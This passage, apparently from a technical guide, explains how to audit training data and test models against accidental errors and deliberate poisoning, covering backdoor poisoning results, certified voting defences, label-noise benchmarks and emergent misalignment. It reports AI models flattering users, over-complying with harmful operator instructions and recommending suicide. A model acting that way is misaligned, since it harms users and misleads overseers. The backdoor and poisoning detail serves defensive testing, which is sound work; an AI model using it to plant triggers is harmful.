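The work of auditing a whole dataset grows in proportion to its size, but the attacker's work may hardly grow at all. If an audit of 500 examples finds nothing, then by the rule of 3/*n*, up to 0.6% of the dataset could still be poisoned, which is 6,000 examples in a million.

The table's figures also hold only if the auditor recognises every poisoned example. If the auditor recognises only half, the chance of finding one in the set of 100,000 drops from 71% to 46%. A malicious alert from Alice labelled "benign" looks like an annotator's mistake, and the more effective poison in the agentic study was ordinary-looking prose. An auditor should therefore record innocent-looking errors too, and check whether they share a name, a phrase or a source.

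Knowing the source of each example can greatly shorten an audit if the auditor has reason to suspect a particular supplier. Suppose 200 suppliers each provided 5,000 examples for a set of one million, and all 250 poisoned examples came from one of them. They make up 5% of that supplier's data, so reading 60 of its examples gives a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. An auditor who doesn't know which supplier to suspect has to read 60 examples from each of the 200, or 12,000 in all, as many as in the random audit. Developers who download finished models may have no training data to audit. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft warning about coding agents, lists poisoned model checkpoints as well as poisoned datasets as ways to make an agent run malicious code.

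### What a failed attack proves

When a planted backdoor doesn't form, the result shows only that this attack failed with this amount of poison and this training procedure. In the agentic study, for example, the researchers also tried an older design for the poisoned documents, with the same model sizes and triggers and the same 0.1% of the text poisoned. For the largest model and the company-name trigger, the older design succeeded on 3.2% of prompts in 32 attempts, compared with 92.7% for the new design. With the rare string, it succeeded on none. Anyone who had tested only the older design would have wrongly concluded that clean training removes almost all such backdoors.

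More poison doesn't always make the attack more successful either. In a separate run, the model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 40 billion tokens that included 50,000 poisoned documents, and the rare string worked on 20.8% of prompts in 32 attempts. In the main experiment, with about ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, it worked on an average of 4.0%. The separate run had only one seed, so luck may explain part of the difference, but the highest of the three seeds in the main experiment reached only 9.4%. A tester who finds that a large dose has little effect can't assume that smaller doses are safe.

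A useful report of a failed attack lists the attack designs, poison doses, random seeds and number of attempts per prompt. It also includes results for a simple backdoor known to work, such as one that makes the model produce gibberish, because if that backdoor also fails to form, the test itself may be faulty.

### Guarantees from partition and vote

A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given answer, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed such a defence for classifiers:

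1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of *k* groups. The rule depends only on the example's own content, so adding one example can't move the others.
2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each group.
3. All the classifiers vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

An added or removed example affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 51 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 38 for "hazard" and 13 for "safe". If an attacker adds 12 examples and each flips a vote, "hazard" still wins by 26 to 25. A thirteenth could reverse the result, so the guarantee for this photograph is 12 examples. In general, the guarantee is about half the gap in votes between the two leading classes, and it can never exceed half the number of classifiers. Changing an existing example counts as a removal and an addition, because the new version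 may belong to a different group.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned example completely controls its classifier. It does not require the developer to have clean data. If at most 12 examples in the set are poisoned, the vote on this photograph is the same as it would have been without them. That vote can still be wrong, since the guarantee covers only changes caused by poisoning. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee extends to backdoors planted through the training data, provided that the trigger alone would not fool a model trained on clean data.

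Accuracy falls because each classifier trains on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on 60,000 handwritten digits and on the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10. The last column gives the largest attack for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

| Dataset and type of attack | Classifiers | Accuracy | Guarantee |
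|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, any change | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 examples |
| Digits, any change | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 examples |
| Photographs, any change | 50 | 70.2% | 9 examples |
| Photographs, any change | 250 | 55.7% | 5 examples |
| Photographs, labels only | 250 | 90.3% | 124 labels |
| Photographs, labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 labels |

For the photographs, using more classifiers made the guarantee smaller, because each one learned too little and their votes were split. Results are much better when the attacker can change only labels, because every classifier can then learn from all the unlabelled photographs and needs only a few labels.

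Much larger guarantees may be impossible for any defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition and vote comes within a constant factor of the best achievable guarantee when the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. This depends on an unproved conjecture. Researchers are also looking for ways to avoid training many models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) develops a method that certifies the training process itself, and suggests combining it with voting.

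### How far the guarantees reach for language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so a change to an early token can affect everything after it. Many changes are harmless, however, such as a different opening word. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes two guarantees. *Stability* means that no attack of a given size can change the text at all, and *validity* means that no such attack can produce a particular harmful output.

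Their largest test used a model that chooses a software tool for each request. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a model with 1 billion weights on each group. For the median request, an attacker would need to control at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the result of the vote, which is close to the maximum of 250 for 500 models. The combined model chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the untuned model. An answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on a single graphics processor, though running the copies in parallel on enough hardware would remove most of the delay.

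The guarantees are much shorter for free text. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of each of three small models on parts of the HH-RLHF preference data. Against one poisoned example, the basic vote guaranteed that the first six tokens of an answer, on average, would stay the same, and a better voting rule extended this to about eight. Against nine poisoned examples, even the better rule covered only about one token. On 26 to 55% of prompts, they could guarantee that the answer would not open with a chosen harmful token despite nine poisoned examples. They also report figures above 90%, but those assume that the attacker has to spread the nine examples over a whole batch of prompts, and an attacker targeting a single prompt can use all nine on it.

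Voting may help against attacks that are too large for the guarantee to cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a published attack, voting lowered the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. Part of this drop may have occurred because each copy trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. But this result covers only one attack, and an attacker who knew about the voting might design a stronger one.

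The 6,000 health answers are too few to guarantee robustness against many poisoned examples. With 20 groups, each model would train on 300 answers, and the guarantee would cover at most ten poisoned examples. Covering 250 would require at least 500 groups, leaving each model no more than 12 answers to train on.

The proof also covers only the data that the developer divides into groups. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 copies all started from the same pretrained model. If an attacker had poisoned that model's pretraining text, as in the agentic study, all 500 copies could have the same backdoor and vote for the same harmful command.

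## Judging whether the result carries over to real use

The errors already in a developer's data may differ from the planted ones in type, number and where they occur. Researchers have compared natural and artificial errors most carefully in classification, and their results conflict on which do more harm.

### Natural and artificial errors at the same rate

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied the errors that arise when a developer collects pictures by searching the web. They had people check whether each of 212,588 images matched its label. They then took two standard collections, one of 100 kinds of object and one of 196 car models, and replaced 5 to 80% of the correct pictures with wrong ones from the web, leaving the labels unchanged. In separate copies, they flipped labels at random at the same rates. The random flips usually did more harm than the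 web errors, and far more harm to networks trained from scratch on the cars.

Human labellers gave the opposite result. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, with three workers for each picture. They also generated artificial errors with the same transition matrix, so trucks were mislabelled as cars equally often in both versions, but the artificial version picked the trucks at random. In the majority vote of the three workers, 9% of the labels were wrong. The human errors lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 0.8 for the artificial ones.

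Two later benchmarks used text. *NoisywikiHow* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) had models match each short instruction to one of 158 goals, so that "Check calories on food packaging" belongs to "Losing Weight". A program imitated "real-world" human errors by replacing an instruction with a very similar one from another category, starting with the instructions that were easiest to confuse. Wu and colleagues conclude from accuracy curves over 20 passes through the data that models generalise better with these errors than with random ones, but their tables of best accuracy don't support this. The two kinds of error did about equal harm at rates of 10 and 20%, and the imitated human errors did slightly more at 40 and 60%.

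*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) used real labelling mistakes in a set of 502,310 product titles from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. Sellers had to choose among 5,692 categories and had put 15% of the products in the wrong one. The correct categories came from customer complaints and clean-ups by Allegro's staff. The sellers' errors lowered accuracy by 11.1 points, compared with 2.9 points for random label flips at the same rate.

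The table gives accuracy on clean test items after ordinary training, without any method for handling errors.

| Task | Share wrong | Clean data | Random or class-based errors | Natural or imitated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, from scratch (Jiang and colleagues) | average over 0–80% | – | 58.3 | 64.9 |
| Objects, fine-tuned | average over 0–80% | – | 82.3 | 81.6 |
| Cars, from scratch | average over 0–80% | – | 53.8 | 77.7 |
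| Cars, fine-tuned | average over 0–80% | – | 70.0 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-10, majority vote (Wei and colleagues) | 9% | 92.9 | 92.1 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three labels | 40% | 92.9 | 86.7 | 77.7 |
| Instructions (Wu and colleagues) | 10% | 61.7 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| Instructions | 60% | 61.7 | 51.5 | 49.8 |
| Products (Rączkowska and colleagues) | 15% | 74.9 | 72.0 | 63.7 |

### Errors near the decision boundary

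The position of the errors relative to a classifier's *decision boundary* explains much of the disagreement. This boundary separates the inputs the classifier assigns to one class from those it assigns to another. Rączkowska and colleagues give the example of an electric toothbrush labelled as a winter tyre. It lies far from any boundary between toothbrushes and tyres, among thousands of correctly labelled toothbrushes, so the error has little influence. A typical mistake by a real seller is to list a ceiling dome as a pendant lamp. That product lies close to the boundary, and other sellers make the same mistake with similar products, so together their errors move the boundary.

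The Allegro model learned its sellers' habits, repeating the seller's mistake on up to 70% of the mislabelled products that it had not seen in training. If 15% of the test products are mislabelled in this way, these repeated mistakes alone could account for up to 10.5 points, which is most of the loss. After random flips, the model almost never reproduced the wrong label. The sellers' errors were also concentrated in certain categories. Sellers often listed safety shoes as derby shoes or ankle boots, for example, and in a substantial number of categories more than half of the labels were wrong, so the overall rate of 15% greatly understates the error there.

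The CIFAR-10 experiment isolates the effect of where errors fall better than the others, because the human and artificial errors had the same class-by-class rates and differed only in which pictures they affected. The human errors fell on ambiguous or misleading pictures. Even so, the size of the effect depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, human errors lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points more than artificial ones at an error rate of 40%. Some of those human "errors" were also reasonable answers, such as labelling a picture of a man holding a flatfish "man" when the official label was "flatfish".

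Jiang and colleagues' web errors were also similar to the correct pictures, so similarity alone doesn't make an error harmful. They suspect that the similarity made the errors less harmful. Another likely reason is that many of the wrong pictures belonged to none of the classes in the test. If a search for "ladybird" returns a ladybird-shaped brooch, a network trained on that picture may learn to call such brooches ladybirds, but this won't lower its test score if no test picture shows a brooch. Wu and colleagues also took many of their replacement texts from outside the 158 categories. In the other two benchmarks, a wrong label always moved an item from one test class into another, so every error worked against a distinction that the test measured.

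For the health model, this suggests that a test with random errors represents an answer pasted under the wrong question fairly well, because that error is like the toothbrush. The test will probably understate the harm of an answer that gives the adult dose for a child, because that error lies on a boundary that matters. A wrong answer about a subject that users have not raised may do no measurable harm until one of them raises it.

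A tester can get closer to human errors by swapping labels between the classes that a trained model confuses, as Khan and Misri did with support tickets. When Rączkowska and colleagues tried this, the score fell by 4.1 points, more than with random flips but far less than the 11.1 points lost to the sellers' own mistakes. To imitate human errors, a tester therefore needs to know which items people mislabel as well as which classes they confuse.

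Defences against wrong labels carry over even less reliably. Rączkowska and colleagues tested nine. The best recovered about 1.3 points of accuracy with artificial errors, but none helped noticeably with the sellers' errors, and three lowered accuracy by 2 to 4.6 points. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy fell much less from its peak late in training with web errors than with random flips, so early stopping can recover less. This isn't a general rule, since one method Wei and colleagues tried raised accuracy with the worst human labels from 77.7% to 92.6%. Still, a developer who chooses a defence because it worked on random flips has little reason to expect the same benefit on real data.

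### When a language model supplied the labels

All four benchmarks concern errors made by people or search engines. Many developers now label their data with a language model, whose errors are easier to reproduce. The tester can run the same model with the same instructions on items whose answers are known, collect its mistakes, and plant them in the training data.

*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) uses a version of this method. GPT-4o-mini sorted items such as books into categories and got about 25 to 58% of them wrong, depending on the dataset. The researchers then set their artificial errors to the same rate in each dataset, so that a comparison would reflect the pattern of errors and not their number. They assume that the language model's mistakes are a realistic substitute for human ones, which matters less to a developer whose labels came from such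 a model. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compares the category confusions of Llama-3-70b and GPT-4 with artificial errors and with the confusions of 164 expert-written labelling rules.

Besides their purpose-built free-text datasets, Chen and colleagues made 16 more by planting bad behaviour at controlled rates in two real collections that developers use to train assistants. This makes the surrounding data realistic, but the errors are still artificial.

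### Whether human-written errors cause broad misalignment

In classification, tests with artificial errors often underestimate the harm that real errors cause. Experiments on emergent misalignment may overestimate it, because language models wrote nearly all the wrong answers used in them.

Wang and colleagues looked for the effect in human-written data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code from public repositories, poor answers to mathematics questions, and flawed questions and answers about many subjects, with better data of each kind for comparison. Within five to ten updates, the models started to give incoherent answers and some that counted as misaligned, and both problems increased together. For every dataset, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned among models that stayed within the researchers' limit on incoherence.

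Several details suggest that this was not ordinary emergent misalignment. The bad data caused only slightly more misalignment than the good data, and not consistently. The "toxic persona" feature, which was active in models trained on artificial bad advice, was mostly inactive here. GPT-4o also made small, often barely noticeable wording changes to four of the datasets, and models trained on the new versions were less incoherent and less misaligned. The unfamiliar style of the human text may have disrupted the model more than the errors in it did.

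The one exception was a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It already gave misaligned answers to 7% of the prompts, and fine-tuning on harmless human data as much as tripled that rate while the answers stayed coherent. The misaligned answers stayed within the few areas where the model had misbehaved before.

These experiments are weaker evidence about human-written health advice than they first appear. Wang and colleagues selected the flawed general questions because they were broken (for instance, by referring to a graph the model couldn't see) or violated OpenAI's content policy, not because their answers were wrong. The limit on incoherence also excluded models that had trained for a long time, so the main result could not show damage that appears late in training. Wang and colleagues say they can't rule out true emergent misalignment from human data.

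In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested whether natural text is enough to cause the effect. They first identified internal features that made four open models misaligned, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. Many of these documents were about villains, domination or abuse. For each of three models, they selected up to 1,000 documents, used a language model to write a matching question for each document and clean up the formatting, and fine-tuned the target model on the resulting pairs.

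At most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and in that run 32% were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, up to 10.8% of answers were misaligned and only 5% were incoherent. The same models had given 17 to 35% misaligned answers after training on artificial bad advice. Artificial pairs based on random web documents also had some effect. In one model, they led to 4.0% misaligned answers, compared with 10.4% for pairs based on the selected documents. Both the subject and the artificial form therefore seem to contribute to misalignment.

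Vetter and colleagues conclude that human-written documents don't reliably cause emergent misalignment. Their measure exaggerates the contrast with artificial pairs, because incoherent answers can't count as misaligned. In one run with human text, 73% of all answers were incoherent and 2.3% were misaligned, so 8.6% of the coherent answers were misaligned. That is not far below the figures for artificial pairs, although it is based on only about 64 coherent answers. The human documents were also stories and blog posts, not wrong advice, and they differed from the artificial pairs in both format and authorship. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these two differences matters.

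The length of training answers can also distort results. Rao and colleagues repeatedly misaligned and repaired models, and most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

A developer whose data comes from people should be careful about predicting broad misalignment from a test with machine-written errors. Adding human-written wrong answers to the test would help, with corrected versions of the same answers as the control. Having one language model lightly rewrite both sets would reduce differences in style. If a language model wrote the real data, a test with machine-written errors is much closer to the actual case.

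### Errors that reached real models

Developers have occasionally traced unwanted behaviour in their own models to a mistake in the data or the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery.

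People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the error in the ratings was consistent, not random. A test that flipped preference labels at random would have revealed little about it. A tester could have imitated the error by favouring the more agreeable answer in a known share of the pairs, and then measuring flattery separately.

The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), a report Anthropic published with the models, describes two problems linked to training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it were in a fictional scenario from Anthropic's research on deceptive models. Anthropic traced this to published transcripts from that research, which had entered the training data. Early versions were also too willing to follow harmful instructions from the businesses that deploy the model, and Anthropic found it had accidentally left out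 a set of training examples meant to prevent this.

Neither case involved wrong answers in the usual sense. The transcripts accurately recorded an experiment, and the second problem came partly from missing examples. An audit that checks each answer for accuracy would have found nothing wrong with either dataset. A tester can imitate missing data by removing one category of examples, then compare the resulting model with one trained on all of them.

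Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a further case in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI used only for internal tests. The model sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked harmless questions about problems in their lives. The researchers think this was probably a side effect of training the model to answer every request, including dangerous ones.

These accounts show that mistakes in data and rewards can change the behaviour of large commercial models. They can't show how often this happens, because they cover only cases that developers noticed, explained and chose to disclose.

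### Estimating the real error rate

Before comparing a test with the real data, the developer needs to estimate how many errors that data contains. The simplest way is to have qualified people check a random sample. If clinicians check 400 of the health answers and find 12 errors, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 5.2%. In a set of 6,000 answers, that is about 95 to 310 errors.

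A language model could check all 6,000 answers at little cost, but its own mistakes would distort the estimate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) develops a statistical correction for such mistakes. It also points out that estimates based on a labelled random sample need fewer assumptions when the goal is only to find an overall rate. The sample has to be random because if the clinicians check only answers that look suspicious, they will overestimate the rate for the whole set and miss errors that look normal.

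The clinicians will also overlook some errors. *Error seeding*, the method from software testing described in the first section, can estimate how many. If the reviewers find 60 of 100 planted errors along with 30 natural ones, and both kinds are equally easy to spot, the batch contained

30 × 100/60 = 50

natural errors, and 20 remain. Chance alone makes this uncertain. Finding 60 of 100 is consistent with a true detection rate of 50 to 70%, which puts the number of natural errors anywhere from 43 to 60, before allowing for luck in how many natural ones the reviewers found.

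A larger problem arises if planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones, because the estimate of remaining errors is then too low. If reviewers catch only 30% of natural errors, the 30 they found imply a total of 100, so 70 remain, more than three times the estimate. This bias is likely because natural errors tend to occur between similar categories. A reviewer will quickly notice a toothbrush labelled as a tyre but may accept a ceiling dome labelled as a pendant lamp.

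Automatic filters have the same weakness. Many flag training examples on which the model has a high loss. When 40% of the data was wrong, Wu and colleagues found that the losses of correct and incorrect examples were clearly different for random flips but overlapped closely for the imitated human errors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*. They count how often a model's prediction disagrees with an example's label during training. Far from the decision boundary, the model almost always disagrees with a wrong label and almost never with a right one. Near the boundary, its predictions keep switching between similar classes, so wrong labels and difficult correct ones receive similar counts. A filter that catches 95% of planted random flips may therefore catch far fewer natural errors, and may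 also discard hard examples that are labelled correctly.

The best planted errors are copies of natural ones. The tester can take mistakes that clinicians found in the audit, such as a confusion between two drugs with similar names, and copy them into other answers. Someone who doesn't know which errors were planted can then try to sort them from the natural ones. If that person succeeds more often than chance, the two kinds differ visibly, and the estimate of remaining errors is probably too low.

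Dividing the audit's error count by the detection rate also corrects for errors the clinicians missed. If they recognise only 60% of errors, finding 12 in 400 answers suggests that about 20 are present. The upper end of the interval rises from 5.2% to 8.6%, and it rises further once the uncertainty in the 60% is included.

### An acceptance rule

The developer can now compare the error rate from the audit with the dose-response curves. They should use the upper end of the interval, because the true rate could plausibly be that high. They should also compare each type of error separately, since 3% random slips and 3% wrong doses can have very different effects.

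Suppose the 12 errors in the audit are six unrelated slips, four pieces of subtly wrong advice, and two doses from the same outdated dosing table. Suppose also that the clinicians recognised every error in the sample. The test results in the table below are invented.

| Type of error | Found in 400 | Upper end of real rate | Highest dose with acceptable harm | Lowest harmful dose | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
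| Unrelated slips | 6 | 3.2% | 5% | 10% | Accept |
| Subtly wrong advice | 4 | 2.5% | 1% | 5% | Test a dose of 3% |
| Outdated dosage table | 2 | 1.8% | none found | 1% | Correct the data |

The developer should reject or clean the data if the upper estimate of the real error rate reaches the lowest dose that did too much harm. A rate below that dose isn't enough to accept the data, because unacceptable harm may begin anywhere between it and the next lower dose. For subtly wrong advice, the test found acceptable harm at 1% and too much at 5%, but the real rate could be 2.5%, which the test didn't cover. Testing one more dose in that range would settle the question with less work than cleaning the whole set.

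Harm should be called "acceptable" only if the test ruled out a loss larger than the developer will tolerate. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough. The scoring sheet should state the largest tolerable loss for each measure.

The audit found only two errors from the outdated table, but they are clustered and consistent, and errors like that can do harm even when the overall error rate is low. Reading every answer about the drugs in that table is probably easier than running any further test. When errors share a feature like this, the developer should also compare the number found with the number planted, because for some behaviours the count matters more than the rate.

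The rule still depends on the planted errors doing about as much harm as the real ones. A developer can check this on a small scale with natural errors. If 3% of answers contain natural errors, clinicians would have to read about 2,000 answers to collect 60 of them. The tester then builds three training sets of 600 answers to the same questions. One contains the 60 natural errors, another contains planted errors in the same 60 places, and the third is entirely correct. If the natural errors do clearly more harm than the planted ones at the same 10% rate, the dose-response curves understate the harm from real errors, and the developer should measure them again with planted errors that better imitate real ones.

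The audit and the rule apply only to data like the sample. A new supplier, a new labelling model or a change in the instructions to annotators can introduce different kinds of errors, so the developer has to audit each new source. Errors that an attacker has disguised need a different approach (see the section on deliberate poisoning).

### What the developer can claim

A careful test supports a narrow statement, such as "With three training runs per dose, replacing 5% of answers with unrelated slips lowered accuracy on verified health questions by less than two points, and our audit puts the real rate of such slips below 3.2%." The statement covers only one starting model, one training procedure, one type of error and one set of questions. A developer who switches to another starting model or doubles the length of training needs to recheck at least part of the dose-response curve, because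 either change can alter how much damage the errors do.

The same test doesn't support broader claims, such as that the model is "robust to bad data", gives safe answers or would resist an attacker. It also can't show that the training data caused a particular bad answer to a user. To show that, the developer would have to find the suspected examples, remove or correct them, retrain, and see whether the behaviour goes away in several runs.

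A harmful result also has limits. If training data with 10% machine-written bad advice made a model broadly malicious, the developer has good reason to remove such advice. But that result is not enough to conclude that 10% ordinary human mistakes would do the same, because both Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues found weak effects with human-written text.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

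The European Union's AI Act has rules for developers of high-risk systems that cover both accidental data errors and poisoning. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pretrained components. The Act sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require a corrupted-data test, but a developer could use an audit and dose-response curves as part of its evidence of compliance.

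These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices. A model that answers general health questions may fall into neither group, so its developer should use the model's intended purpose to determine its legal category.
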